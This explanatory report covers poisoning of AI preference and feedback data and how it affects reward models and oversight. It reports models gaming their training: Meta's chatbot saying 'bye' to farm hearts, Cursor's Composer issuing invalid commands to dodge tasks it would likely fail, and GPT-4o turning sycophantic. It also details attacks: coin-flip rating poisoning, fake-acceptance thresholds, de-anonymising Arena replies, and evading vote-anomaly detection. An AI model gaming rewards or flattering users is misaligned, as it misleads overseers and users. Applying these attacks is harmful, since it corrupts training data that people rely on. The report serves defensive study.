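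Forum votes are a partial exception, because developers such as Alibaba use them at the start of reward-model training and add vetted comparisons afterwards. In the WorldPM experiments, forum votes made much less difference when a large set of vetted comparisons followed. If false votes lose influence as honest ones do, a large set of clean comparisons would remove much of their effect. The repair experiments don't test this directly, because their early poison was example answers or images to imitate, not false votes in a reward model's first training set.

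## Votes and thumbs given directly to chatbots

Users who give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up are judging text the model itself wrote, which avoids the main technical weakness of forum votes. Developers also get these ratings for free. But anyone with an account can submit them, and some developers turn them into rewards within hours.

### From a click to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people can attach to replies from its chatbot, Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

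The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. The model uses single replies instead of preference pairs. A reply without a heart counts as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or just didn't click.

During reinforcement learning, the team combined this score with rewards for helpfulness and safety trained on expert annotators' judgments. They tried three weights for the hearts and tested each resulting model on at least a million prompts from real users.

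| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, but they also said goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user typing gibberish. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers did not want.

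The experiment also shows how few clicks such a system may depend on. At the baseline rate, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% gain (with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 19%) amounts to about 97 extra hearts. A narrow subject would draw far fewer hearts. If people asked about blenders 50,000 times, about 50 replies would get a heart at the usual rate, and a manufacturer could double that with 50 false ones.

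Han and colleagues acknowledge that some feedback is adversarial. Filtering out feedback that favoured unsafe replies helped only slightly, so they left adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. That may work against feedback that favours dangerous replies, but there is no reason for a safety reward to penalise a reply for recommending a particular blender.

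The code editor Cursor learns from what programmers do with its suggestions. Its Tab model proposes code, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

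0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which implies about as many accepted suggestions as before and far fewer unwanted ones.

The same formula gives the share of false acceptances an attacker would need. Suppose programmers accept a suggestion to install a certain software package 20% of the time, so the model should learn not to show it. If false acceptances made up just over 6% of the responses to that suggestion, the observed rate would pass 25% and the model would learn to show it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so faking that share would be very hard for common code, but perhaps not for an obscure package.

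Attackers might be able to fake feedback without using the editor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method in which a plug-in on the user's computer reports whether the user accepted each suggestion. Unless the server checked these reports, someone could alter the plug-in to send false ones.

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a retrained version every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. The team had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue invalid commands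 on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when the model isn't helping. Fake users would not provide that protection. Frequent releases also help an attacker, who could check for results the same day instead of waiting a year for a developer to use forum votes. The attacker would still have to outweigh honest users in a large batch of data and get past the tests that Cursor runs before each release.

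### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, their clicks probably made the problem worse.

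OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. Three days after completing the release, it began restoring the previous version.

The users were real people, so the episode shows how powerful their feedback can be, but it is not evidence that anyone had contaminated it. The effect of the thumbs ratings is also hard to isolate because the update included newer data and changes to memory. The episode does reveal a weakness in testing, since a trial that counts thumbs-ups is unlikely to expose the harm done by training on them. If fake accounts contributed to both the training feedback and the trial, they could make a bad update look popular.

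In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Teaching a model a false claim

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies what one dishonest user could do with ordinary access to a chatbot. The attacker can choose prompts and rate replies but can't write the replies, which seems to prevent him from teaching the model something it would never say, such as that an animal called a wag lives in the African jungle.

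The attacker can't reward a reply that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears teaches the model nothing. He therefore asks the model to flip a coin. On heads, it should say that a wag is an African jungle animal, and on tails that no such species exists. He gives the false reply a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. In a second version, he adds "What is a Wag?" to the prompt so that the model associates the false reply with a question other people might ask.

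The researchers simulated a log of 2,000 examples of user feedback. The attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, which stood in for ordinary users. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using KTO, a method similar to DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each reply. Before training, the model chose the false claim on 5% of two-choice questions. Afterwards it chose it on 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%.

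Guessing would give 50%, so after the simpler attack the model chose between the two answers roughly at chance. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering two choices, the model gave its original answer, even when the attacker had supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers.

Insecure code was easier to promote. The attacker rewarded code that doesn't check a website's security certificate. With 10% of the feedback, the attacker got the model to write such code in 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows is easier than teaching it something new. If so, teaching a chatbot about an invented animal is harder than getting it to recommend a company's existing blender more often.

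The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. In an experiment with false financial news, the model chose the falsehood 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary ratings mostly concerned other subjects, so adding more of them did little to correct the false claim. On a real service, some honest users would ask about the same news and reject the falsehood.

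A commercial product might not meet the experiment's other conditions either:

- The developer would have to train on user ratings without much filtering. A simple search could find prompts that ask for a coin flip.
- The ratings would need enough influence compared with the developer's other rewards.
- One person would have to submit hundreds of ratings without anyone noticing, or spread them over many accounts.
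- The training method would have to be vulnerable. With DPO, the researchers report an effect of about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the KTO results, but it is much weaker.

Hillel and colleagues trained only models with 7 billion parameters and did not attack any deployed product. But when they asked GPT-5 to flip a coin, it gave the attacker's reply 43% of the time, so a much stronger model would also produce false replies for an attacker to reward.

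### How Arena uses votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where the public compares chatbots. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives a score to each chatbot rather than to each reply. The resulting rankings are important to AI companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

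Arena's data also help developers improve their models. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena publishes some of its data and gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models. Under an earlier policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers could get early access to data that included their own models' answers.

In October 2026, Arena announced that it had trained image generators on five million votes, combined with rewards based on written criteria. One of these models, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's image ranking. This is direct evidence that training on public votes can improve a model's standing with the public. But, as with SHP's Reddit votes, false votes in both the training data and the ranking could make a model appear to have improved when it had not.

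### Simulated attacks on the ranking

To promote a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise its anonymous replies. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. The first is to ask "Who are you?", which usually revealed a model's family, but Arena discards votes when a reply names the model. The second is to collect each model's replies to chosen prompts in advance and train a simple program on their word counts. With the best prompts, the program recognised the chosen model with more than 95% accuracy.

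Huang and colleagues then simulated false votes on a copy of Arena's voting records. Min, Pang and colleagues ran similar simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). Both teams used about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models, and neither added false votes to the live ranking.

| Simulation | Change in rank | False votes | Comparisons the attacker had to request |
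|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Min and colleagues | up about 10 places | up to 20,000 | 20,000 |

Huang and colleagues' attacker votes only when he thinks the target model has appeared, which happens in about one comparison in 65. Min and colleagues' attacker can use every comparison, because the Bradley–Terry model makes each chatbot's score depend on the others'. When a rival ranked just above the target is compared with a third chatbot, a false vote against the rival can help the target pass it. This strategy raised chatbots five or six places even when they appeared in none of the rigged comparisons.

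In the simulation that produced the ten-place rise, the attacker knew every model's identity. The target models also started at about 92nd place on average, and low-ranked models are easier to move because they have fewer votes. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to guess identities while other people were voting. Target models rose an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting history and three when the attacker had only the public scores.

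These attacks would affect preference data differently. The 3,127 votes for one model are only about 0.2% of the 1.7 million, but they all favour its answers, so a reward model trained on them might learn to score that company's style higher. Min and colleagues' strategy could add over 1% false votes, but these would favour whichever models helped the target's rank, so they might behave more like random errors in training data.

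### Arena's defences

Arena already had some protection when these studies appeared. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists bot detection, daily limits on votes from each IP address, and removal of the most frequently repeated prompts. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on further measures, including logins and tests to tell humans from bots.

Repeated prompts make an attack cheaper because the attacker can reuse a program trained to recognise replies to them. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without defences, almost all of it for preparing that program. If Arena accepted each prompt only once, preparing for each comparison would cost about $2.20, and the 206,000 comparisons needed to move a model from fifth to first would cost about $450,000. A company promoting its own model could avoid much of this expense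 by hiding a recognisable pattern, or watermark, in the model's output.

Arena can also look for users with unusual preferences, but an attacker can hide by voting normally some of the time. In Min and colleagues' simulations, casting about 20% of votes normally lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong expectation about which model would win. The attacker still gained six or seven places, and on the real site this filter would also discard honest votes for weaker models that gave better answers.

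According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It described these votes as arbitrary, which could mean careless clicking rather than an organised attack. Some of the site's newer rankings also use measures other than votes. The changelog records an October 2026 change to one such measure, which counts how often an AI agent's commands fail.

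New models are still easier to promote with false votes than established ones, because they have fewer votes. Under the 2026 policy, Arena waits for a model's score to stabilise, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. On the scale that Min and colleagues describe, a model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of beating its opponent. If a model has won 500 of 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, 50 false wins would raise its score by 400 × log10(550/500), or about 17 points. If it had won 25,000 of 50,000, the same 50 false wins would add about a third of a point.

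TTS Arena, a site that ranks speech generators, makes it harder for attackers to prepare for a prompt by basing its public ranking only on votes for prompts that it picks at random and that nobody has used before. It also records suspicious votes without counting them, so an attacker may not realise that the votes have failed.

### Confirmed cases

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of false feedback changing a deployed chatbot, or of a successful campaign of false votes on Arena. In January 2025, Arena's developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because careful attackers would be hard to detect and developers have little reason to publicise an attack.

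The best-known distortion of Arena's ranking involved real votes. In April 2025, Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4, and Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could test many versions and publish only the best score.

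A company that tests several versions of a model and keeps the best score can raise its ranking even if the versions are equally good. Suppose it tests 27 identical models and each gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. By chance, the best score would typically be about 22 points above the true one, about as much as 70 false wins would add. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, LMArena has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes should correct a lucky score, but they won't remove the advantage of a model designed to please voters.

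## AI judgments recorded as human judgments

Developers who distrust public votes can pay people to compare answers instead. But a paid rater can paste the two answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, which the dataset will record as a human preference. This takes no fake reviews or accounts, and the rater may not intend to harm the model.

### Hired raters who use chatbots

OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors to improve its models, some of whom rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying these contractors had fired several of them for using AI. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, one of the suppliers, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed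 to have used one. The firings are evidence that the problem exists, but they don't establish how many labels it affects.

According to an internal document, AI-text detectors are unreliable and the people who check contractors' work should not use them. These checkers look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. The first two signs appear only in written comments, so if a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks that answer, the only sign left is her speed. She can avoid showing it by waiting before she clicks.

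Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices do limited harm, but judgments copied from a chatbot are more likely to bias the data, because raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to differ from human opinion in the same direction.

Researchers noticed the problem soon after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Chatbots are good at summarising, and the researchers did not know whether the estimate would hold for other tasks.

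Later figures vary widely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% submitted text they had evidently not composed at the keyboard. Those studies included measures to deter cheating, which may explain part of the difference, and keystroke counts would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. By contrast, CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* reports that researchers at a Max Planck Institute found that nearly half of their respondents pasted answers.

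These figures all concern written answers. Raters choose between two responses with one click, so a chatbot saves them no typing, but it saves them from reading two long answers. The share of preference labels that come from chatbots could therefore be lower or higher than any of these estimates.

Someone other than the person hired may also be doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which pays contractors in Europe and the United States much more than those in poorer countries. Someone who buys an account may judge every pair carefully, but a developer who wanted European opinions would be getting opinions from elsewhere.

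### Fully automated respondents

Software can also take a survey without a person reading the questions. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that gave a language model an invented age, education, income and home state, and had it answer as that person. The program imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. In 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless respondents. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the main model typed 17 every time.

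A developer would have the same difficulty checking whether raters are paying attention by hiding a few easy comparisons among the real ones, because a language model that can follow a survey can also recognise an obviously bad answer.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey is much easier than keeping a paid account. Platforms such as Prolific track each participant's identity, device and behaviour over time, and Westwood did not test his program against those checks. The critics also want researchers to distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot and a program that works alone. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the reputation of such platforms.

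Some evidence supports their objection. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. It detected automation in 11% to 16% of respondents in the Mechanical Turk samples, but in no more than 1% in any other sample. The automated respondents it detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and created its detection tool. If the results are right, a developer who hires through a well-run platform should worry less about automated raters than about human raters who use chatbots.

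### AI-written peer reviews

Hiring experts doesn't solve the problem either, judging by scientists' peer reviews. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and applied it to later reviews from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the journal *Nature Communications*.

| Reviews classified as AI-generated | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
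|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.1% | 0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| *Nature Communications* | 0% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 12.3% |

The detector flagged only two of the 3,824 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023, so ordinary false positives can't account for the 392 it flagged in 2025. It may have missed other machine-written reviews, because all its machine-written training examples came from one model with one prompt. The journal's reviewers seem to have started using AI later than ICLR's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) found a sharp rise in machine-written text in machine-learning reviews after ChatGPT's release, but no significant rise in Nature-family journals at that time.

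A flagged review may still contain an expert's own judgment, polished by a chatbot. *Twice-Told Critiques* cites a randomised trial at another conference, ICML 2026, which prohibited AI for some papers and reviewers and allowed limited use for others. Allowing limited use made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but hardly changed scores or decisions. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to train a model on the scores, but it does not show what happens when a chatbot does the whole review.

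Reviewers' criticisms have become more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer lists five problems, another lists eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%. The average overlap between ICLR reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference. The average number of new problems that a third reviewer added to those listed by the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

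Overlap between reviews that the detector had not flagged also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Reviewers may have asked a chatbot what was wrong with a paper and then written the review themselves, which a detector that examines wording would miss. But the papers may also have had more obvious faults that year. The measurement also depended on a language model, which listed and matched the problems, though repeating the analysis with three other models on a smaller sample also showed a rise.

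If undetected AI use did cause part of the rise, deleting flagged reviews would not restore the variety of opinion that a developer wants from several experts. A developer who trained a model on the reviews would count one chatbot's opinion several times, as with votes from sybil accounts.

### Agents that click like, and platforms that write reviews

Some people now let AI agents manage their social media accounts, and these agents can like posts. A platform stores such a like under the user's name and may use it to choose what she sees next. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated this with 50 user profiles and a feed that ranks a post higher if it resembles the user's profile and her recent likes:

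score = similarity to profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

Suppose a post's similarity to a user's profile is 0.7. If the post has nothing in common with her recent likes, it scores 0.7. If her agent has been liking posts with a similarity of 0.8 to this one, the post scores 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26. The agent's earlier likes therefore affect which posts it sees later.

The researchers mixed 200 posts designed to exploit this with 2,000 ordinary ones. Six language models served as the agent. With each, planted posts that poorly matched the profile filled half of the feed after an average of 180 to 250 rounds of browsing. The simulation left out other users and the popularity of posts, both of which would affect a real feed.

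The user may not have seen any of these posts. If the platform also trained a recommender system on the stored likes, the agent's choices would affect what the system recommends to people with similar profiles. Account checks might not help, since the account belongs to a real person who chose to use the agent. Her likes would still express her preferences if the agent followed her instructions well, but the platform can't tell whether a stored like records her judgment or the agent's.

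Platforms can also write reviews themselves. A travel site that has many star ratings without text can use a language model to turn them into reviews for training a recommender system. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) tested this with hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. Systems trained on the generated text predicted people's ratings better than systems trained without any text, but worse than those trained on human reviews. Systems trained on human reviews also performed well on machine-written ones, while those trained on machine-written reviews did worse on both kinds.

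The generated reviews matched ratings that real guests had given but lacked the guests' reasons for them. A platform that generates such reviews can exclude them later, but anyone who receives the data without knowing its origin wouldn't know which reviews to remove.

### How a small bias could grow

AI judgments recorded as human ones can harm preference data when models and people prefer different things, and language models seem to favour text written by language models. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by AI. The models consistently tended to choose the options described by AI.

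Suppose people are evenly split between a plain answer and one in a typical chatbot style, while chatbots choose the chatbot style 60% of the time. If 30% of the labels recorded as human come from chatbots, the chatbot style wins 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives the chatbot style a score 0.12 higher than the plain one, even though people have no overall preference between them.

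Training can enlarge that gap. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people select some of a model's outputs, the next version trains on the selection, and the cycle repeats. If people choose from a large number of outputs, with probabilities that follow the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry, then for any two kinds of output

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap)

A gap of 0.12 multiplies a style's odds by about 1.13 each round, so a style that starts at 50% of the outputs would reach 77% after ten rounds and 92% after twenty. Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeating the cycle drives the model towards whatever the selection favours most. This is useful if the selection reflects what people want, but it amplifies any bias in the selection just as reliably.

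RLHF can produce the same shift in a single round. Its optimal solution has the same form as the equation above, but with the score gap divided by β, the strength of the drift penalty. If β is 0.1, the gap of 0.12 becomes 1.2, and reaching the optimal solution would raise the style's share from 50% to 77%, though real training usually stops short of that.

The proof assumes conditions that real systems meet only roughly. Each version must reproduce its training data perfectly, and the people selecting outputs must keep the same preferences. Selection also can't favour a kind of output the model never produces. Fresh human data limits the drift. If half of the training data in each round were new human writing, and 50% of that writing used the chatbot style, the style would settle at about 53% instead of taking over. This protection weakens if the supposedly human writing also comes from chatbots.

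Wei and Zhang (2025) later studied selections that are noisy or dishonest, for example because a competitor has recruited people to choose badly. They identified conditions under which the cycle still moves towards users' real preferences, and designed attacks that push it away from those preferences. A hidden chatbot bias would have a similar effect without an attacker. Nobody has shown that this has happened to a commercial model. Developers who rewrite their instructions to raters or change their training methods between versions would interrupt the cycle.

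### The argument about human oversight

People can't read every answer that a chatbot gives, so they oversee it partly through reward models and tests. Hidden AI judgments could undermine both at once:

1. A reward model stands in for human judgment when a developer trains a chatbot.
2. The developer checks the reward model by measuring how often it agrees with human labels that it did not see in training.
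3. Those test labels often come from the same raters or the same website as the training labels.
4. If chatbots secretly supplied some of both, a reward model that has learned the chatbots' preferences will agree with more of the test labels.
5. A good test result therefore doesn't establish that the reward model agrees with people.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, polished one, but 30% of the labels come from chatbots that always pick the long one. The short answer then wins only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the recorded comparisons. When tested on those comparisons, a reward model that favours the long answer scores 58%, while one that favours the short answer scores 42%. The developer would choose the model that favours the long answer, although only 40% of people agree with it.

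Wu found that accuracy can hide corrupted training labels even when the test labels are unaltered. If the test labels also include AI judgments recorded as human ones, measured accuracy could rise as the reward model moves further from human opinion. A larger test set with the same flaw would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

An experiment at MIT gives some support for the fourth step. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. People who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the mix of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used these labels to grade language models, the same models scored significantly higher.

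The workers in this experiment did not cheat. Those who saw suggestions took no less time than those who didn't, failed simple comprehension checks no more often, and felt more confident about the task. A developer who asked people to review AI labels might therefore see attentive, confident workers and a high rate of agreement, and overestimate the quality of the labels.

The experiment involved sorting text into themes, not choosing between chatbot answers, and it did not train a reward model. The argument also holds only if the test labels are contaminated in the same way. A developer who collects test labels separately, under supervision, will detect the reward model that favours the long answer.

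### Can AI labels be good enough?

Some AI labels are more accurate than the human labels they replace. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders on classification tasks from 14 research papers. The models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and more often than crowd workers did. In the keystroke study, people who had apparently outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A developer might get better data from a rater who secretly uses a good model than from one who clicks at random.

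That reply is convincing for tasks with detailed instructions and a fairly clear answer. It is weaker for preferences, where the label is supposed to record what a particular person likes. A chatbot can correctly predict the most common opinion on every pair of answers and still leave out the minority who disagree. If 70% of people prefer one answer, honest choices split 70 to 30, but the choices of a chatbot that always picks the popular answer split 100 to 0.

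Copied labels can also reduce accuracy when a developer combines several raters' judgments. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of judging a pair correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. Then suppose that, without the developer's knowledge, three of them copy the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time. Each of the three is now more accurate, but they always form the majority, so the combined label is right only 80% of the time.

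Developers train successful models on feedback that openly comes from AI, so machine preferences need not ruin a model. But developers need human labels to check that feedback against. If those labels secretly came from AI too, the two sets might agree closely without either reflecting what people want. Developers who use AI feedback may therefore need fewer human labels, but it becomes more important that those labels are trustworthy.

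Ordinary checks might not expose raters who copy a chatbot's judgments. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways to monitor people who label preferences, one based on expert judgments and the other on the rater's self-consistency. A rater who copies a chatbot could look very consistent, because the chatbot will often give the same verdict when shown the same pair again.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that needs neither text nor known correct answers. The developer first has a language model answer the questions, then looks for agreement between raters that the model's answers can't explain. Take only the pairs for which the model chose answer A:

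- **Two honest raters.** Each chooses A on 70% of these pairs. They agree on 75% of pairs when they judge the same one. If the developer instead matches one rater's choice on one pair with the other's choice on a different pair, they agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The difference of 17 points shows that both are responding to something in the answers beyond what the model's verdict reveals.
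- **A copier and an honest rater.** The copier always chooses A, and the honest rater does so 70% of the time. They agree on 70% of pairs whether or not the developer matches the same ones, so the difference is zero.

The method gives the copier no credit for agreeing with other people, however often she does. In tests on two sets of subjective labels and five language models, researchers first accounted for the developer's own sample from the same model. Human answers then had more in common with one another than the model's repeated answers did. The method works less well if raters use a different model from the developer's, and someone who forms an opinion and then selectively mixes it with a chatbot's is harder to catch. It also needs several identifiable raters for each question, so a developer who has only a forum's vote totals can't use it.

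## Defences in collecting, combining and training on ratings

A developer can defend against false ratings when collecting them, combining them into labels, training on them, and testing the finished model. Early decisions limit later ones, because many defences depend on knowing who gave each rating, and nobody can recover that from a vote total.

### Older data and checked accounts

The simplest defence is to use data from before ChatGPT's release, which avoids chatbot text but not bought votes. The developer needs a copy made before the release, because a current copy of a 2019 discussion may contain recent edits and votes. An old copy also becomes less useful every year, since it contains no opinions on newer software and its answers look less and less like those of current chatbots.

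When collecting new data, the developer can ask raters for evidence that they are real customers, such as a purchase, a paid subscription or a phone number. Amazon sellers got past purchase checks by refunding their reviewers, so a check mostly makes an attack more expensive. If an attacker pays $20 for an account and casts 500 votes with it, each vote costs four cents. If the developer counts at most five votes per account on any one subject, each counted vote on that subject costs $4.

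Identity checks can skew the data, because people who refuse to give a phone number may have different preferences from those who agree. These checks also do almost nothing to stop people from selling votes from their own accounts.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a stronger check in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that someone is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, then gives her a digital one. When she joins a website, her phone proves that she has a valid credential without revealing which one. The site receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she returns, so she can't use the credential to open a second account there. Each site receives a different pseudonym, so two sites can't use them to discover that they share a user. The issuer acts as the trusted authority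 that a network needs to keep out sybils, according to Douceur's proof.

The design protects privacy better than showing a passport to every website, but it still exposes some personal information. The issuer has to examine documents or physical features, so it learns who has applied. On a chatbot site, a permanent pseudonym links all of a person's ratings, and her prompts may contain enough detail to identify her. People who lack documents or distrust every issuer would have no say in the training data.

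If a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts. People can also rent out their credentials or let an AI agent use them. A credential shows only that a person holds the account, not that they made the judgment, so a hired rater with a valid credential could still paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice.

### Records of who rated what

For each rating, a developer can store a pseudonymous rater number, the time, both answers in the order the rater saw them, and any score on display. If an account later turns out to be fake, the developer can delete all its votes and rebuild the labels. Storing these records creates a privacy risk, and a forum may refuse to share them with outsiders.

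The records should also show how each item was assigned to its raters. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) showed that whoever assigns the work can influence a model even if every rater is honest. Suppose Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and less likely to call political answers unsafe. If Alice gets the health answer and Bob the political one, both answers are more likely to be labelled unsafe than if the raters swapped.

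The researchers tested this with existing ratings that 48 people had given to the hazards in road videos. In each simulation, every person rated 18 videos and every training video got three ratings. When the assignments used people's past ratings to push scores up, the trained model scored new videos 3.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than models trained on assignments that ignored past ratings. When the assignments aimed to push scores down, the model's scores were 3.5 points lower. Results for judgments of chatbot safety varied more. The share of answers that the model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72% in one test and from 0% to 5% in another.

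An auditor who counted only the ratings per person and per item would have found nothing wrong. On the road videos, Liu and colleagues reduced the effect by setting some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings. A forum can't do this because its users choose what to rate. A company could therefore direct its fans to the questions where their sincere votes would help it most.

### Limiting the influence of new accounts

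In *The Influence Limiter* (2007), Resnick and Sami designed a way to limit new accounts' influence on a recommender system. Each account starts with a very small reputation and can move a prediction only in proportion to its reputation.

Suppose the system gives Alice a 60% chance of liking a blender, and a new account's five-star rating would normally raise this to 90%. If the account has a reputation of 0.01, the prediction moves only 1% of the way, to 60.3%. Alice then tries the blender, and the system compares the squared errors of the 60% and 90% predictions. If she likes it, the errors are 0.16 and 0.01, so the account's reputation grows by 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. If she dislikes it, the errors are 0.36 and 0.81, so the reputation shrinks by 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045.

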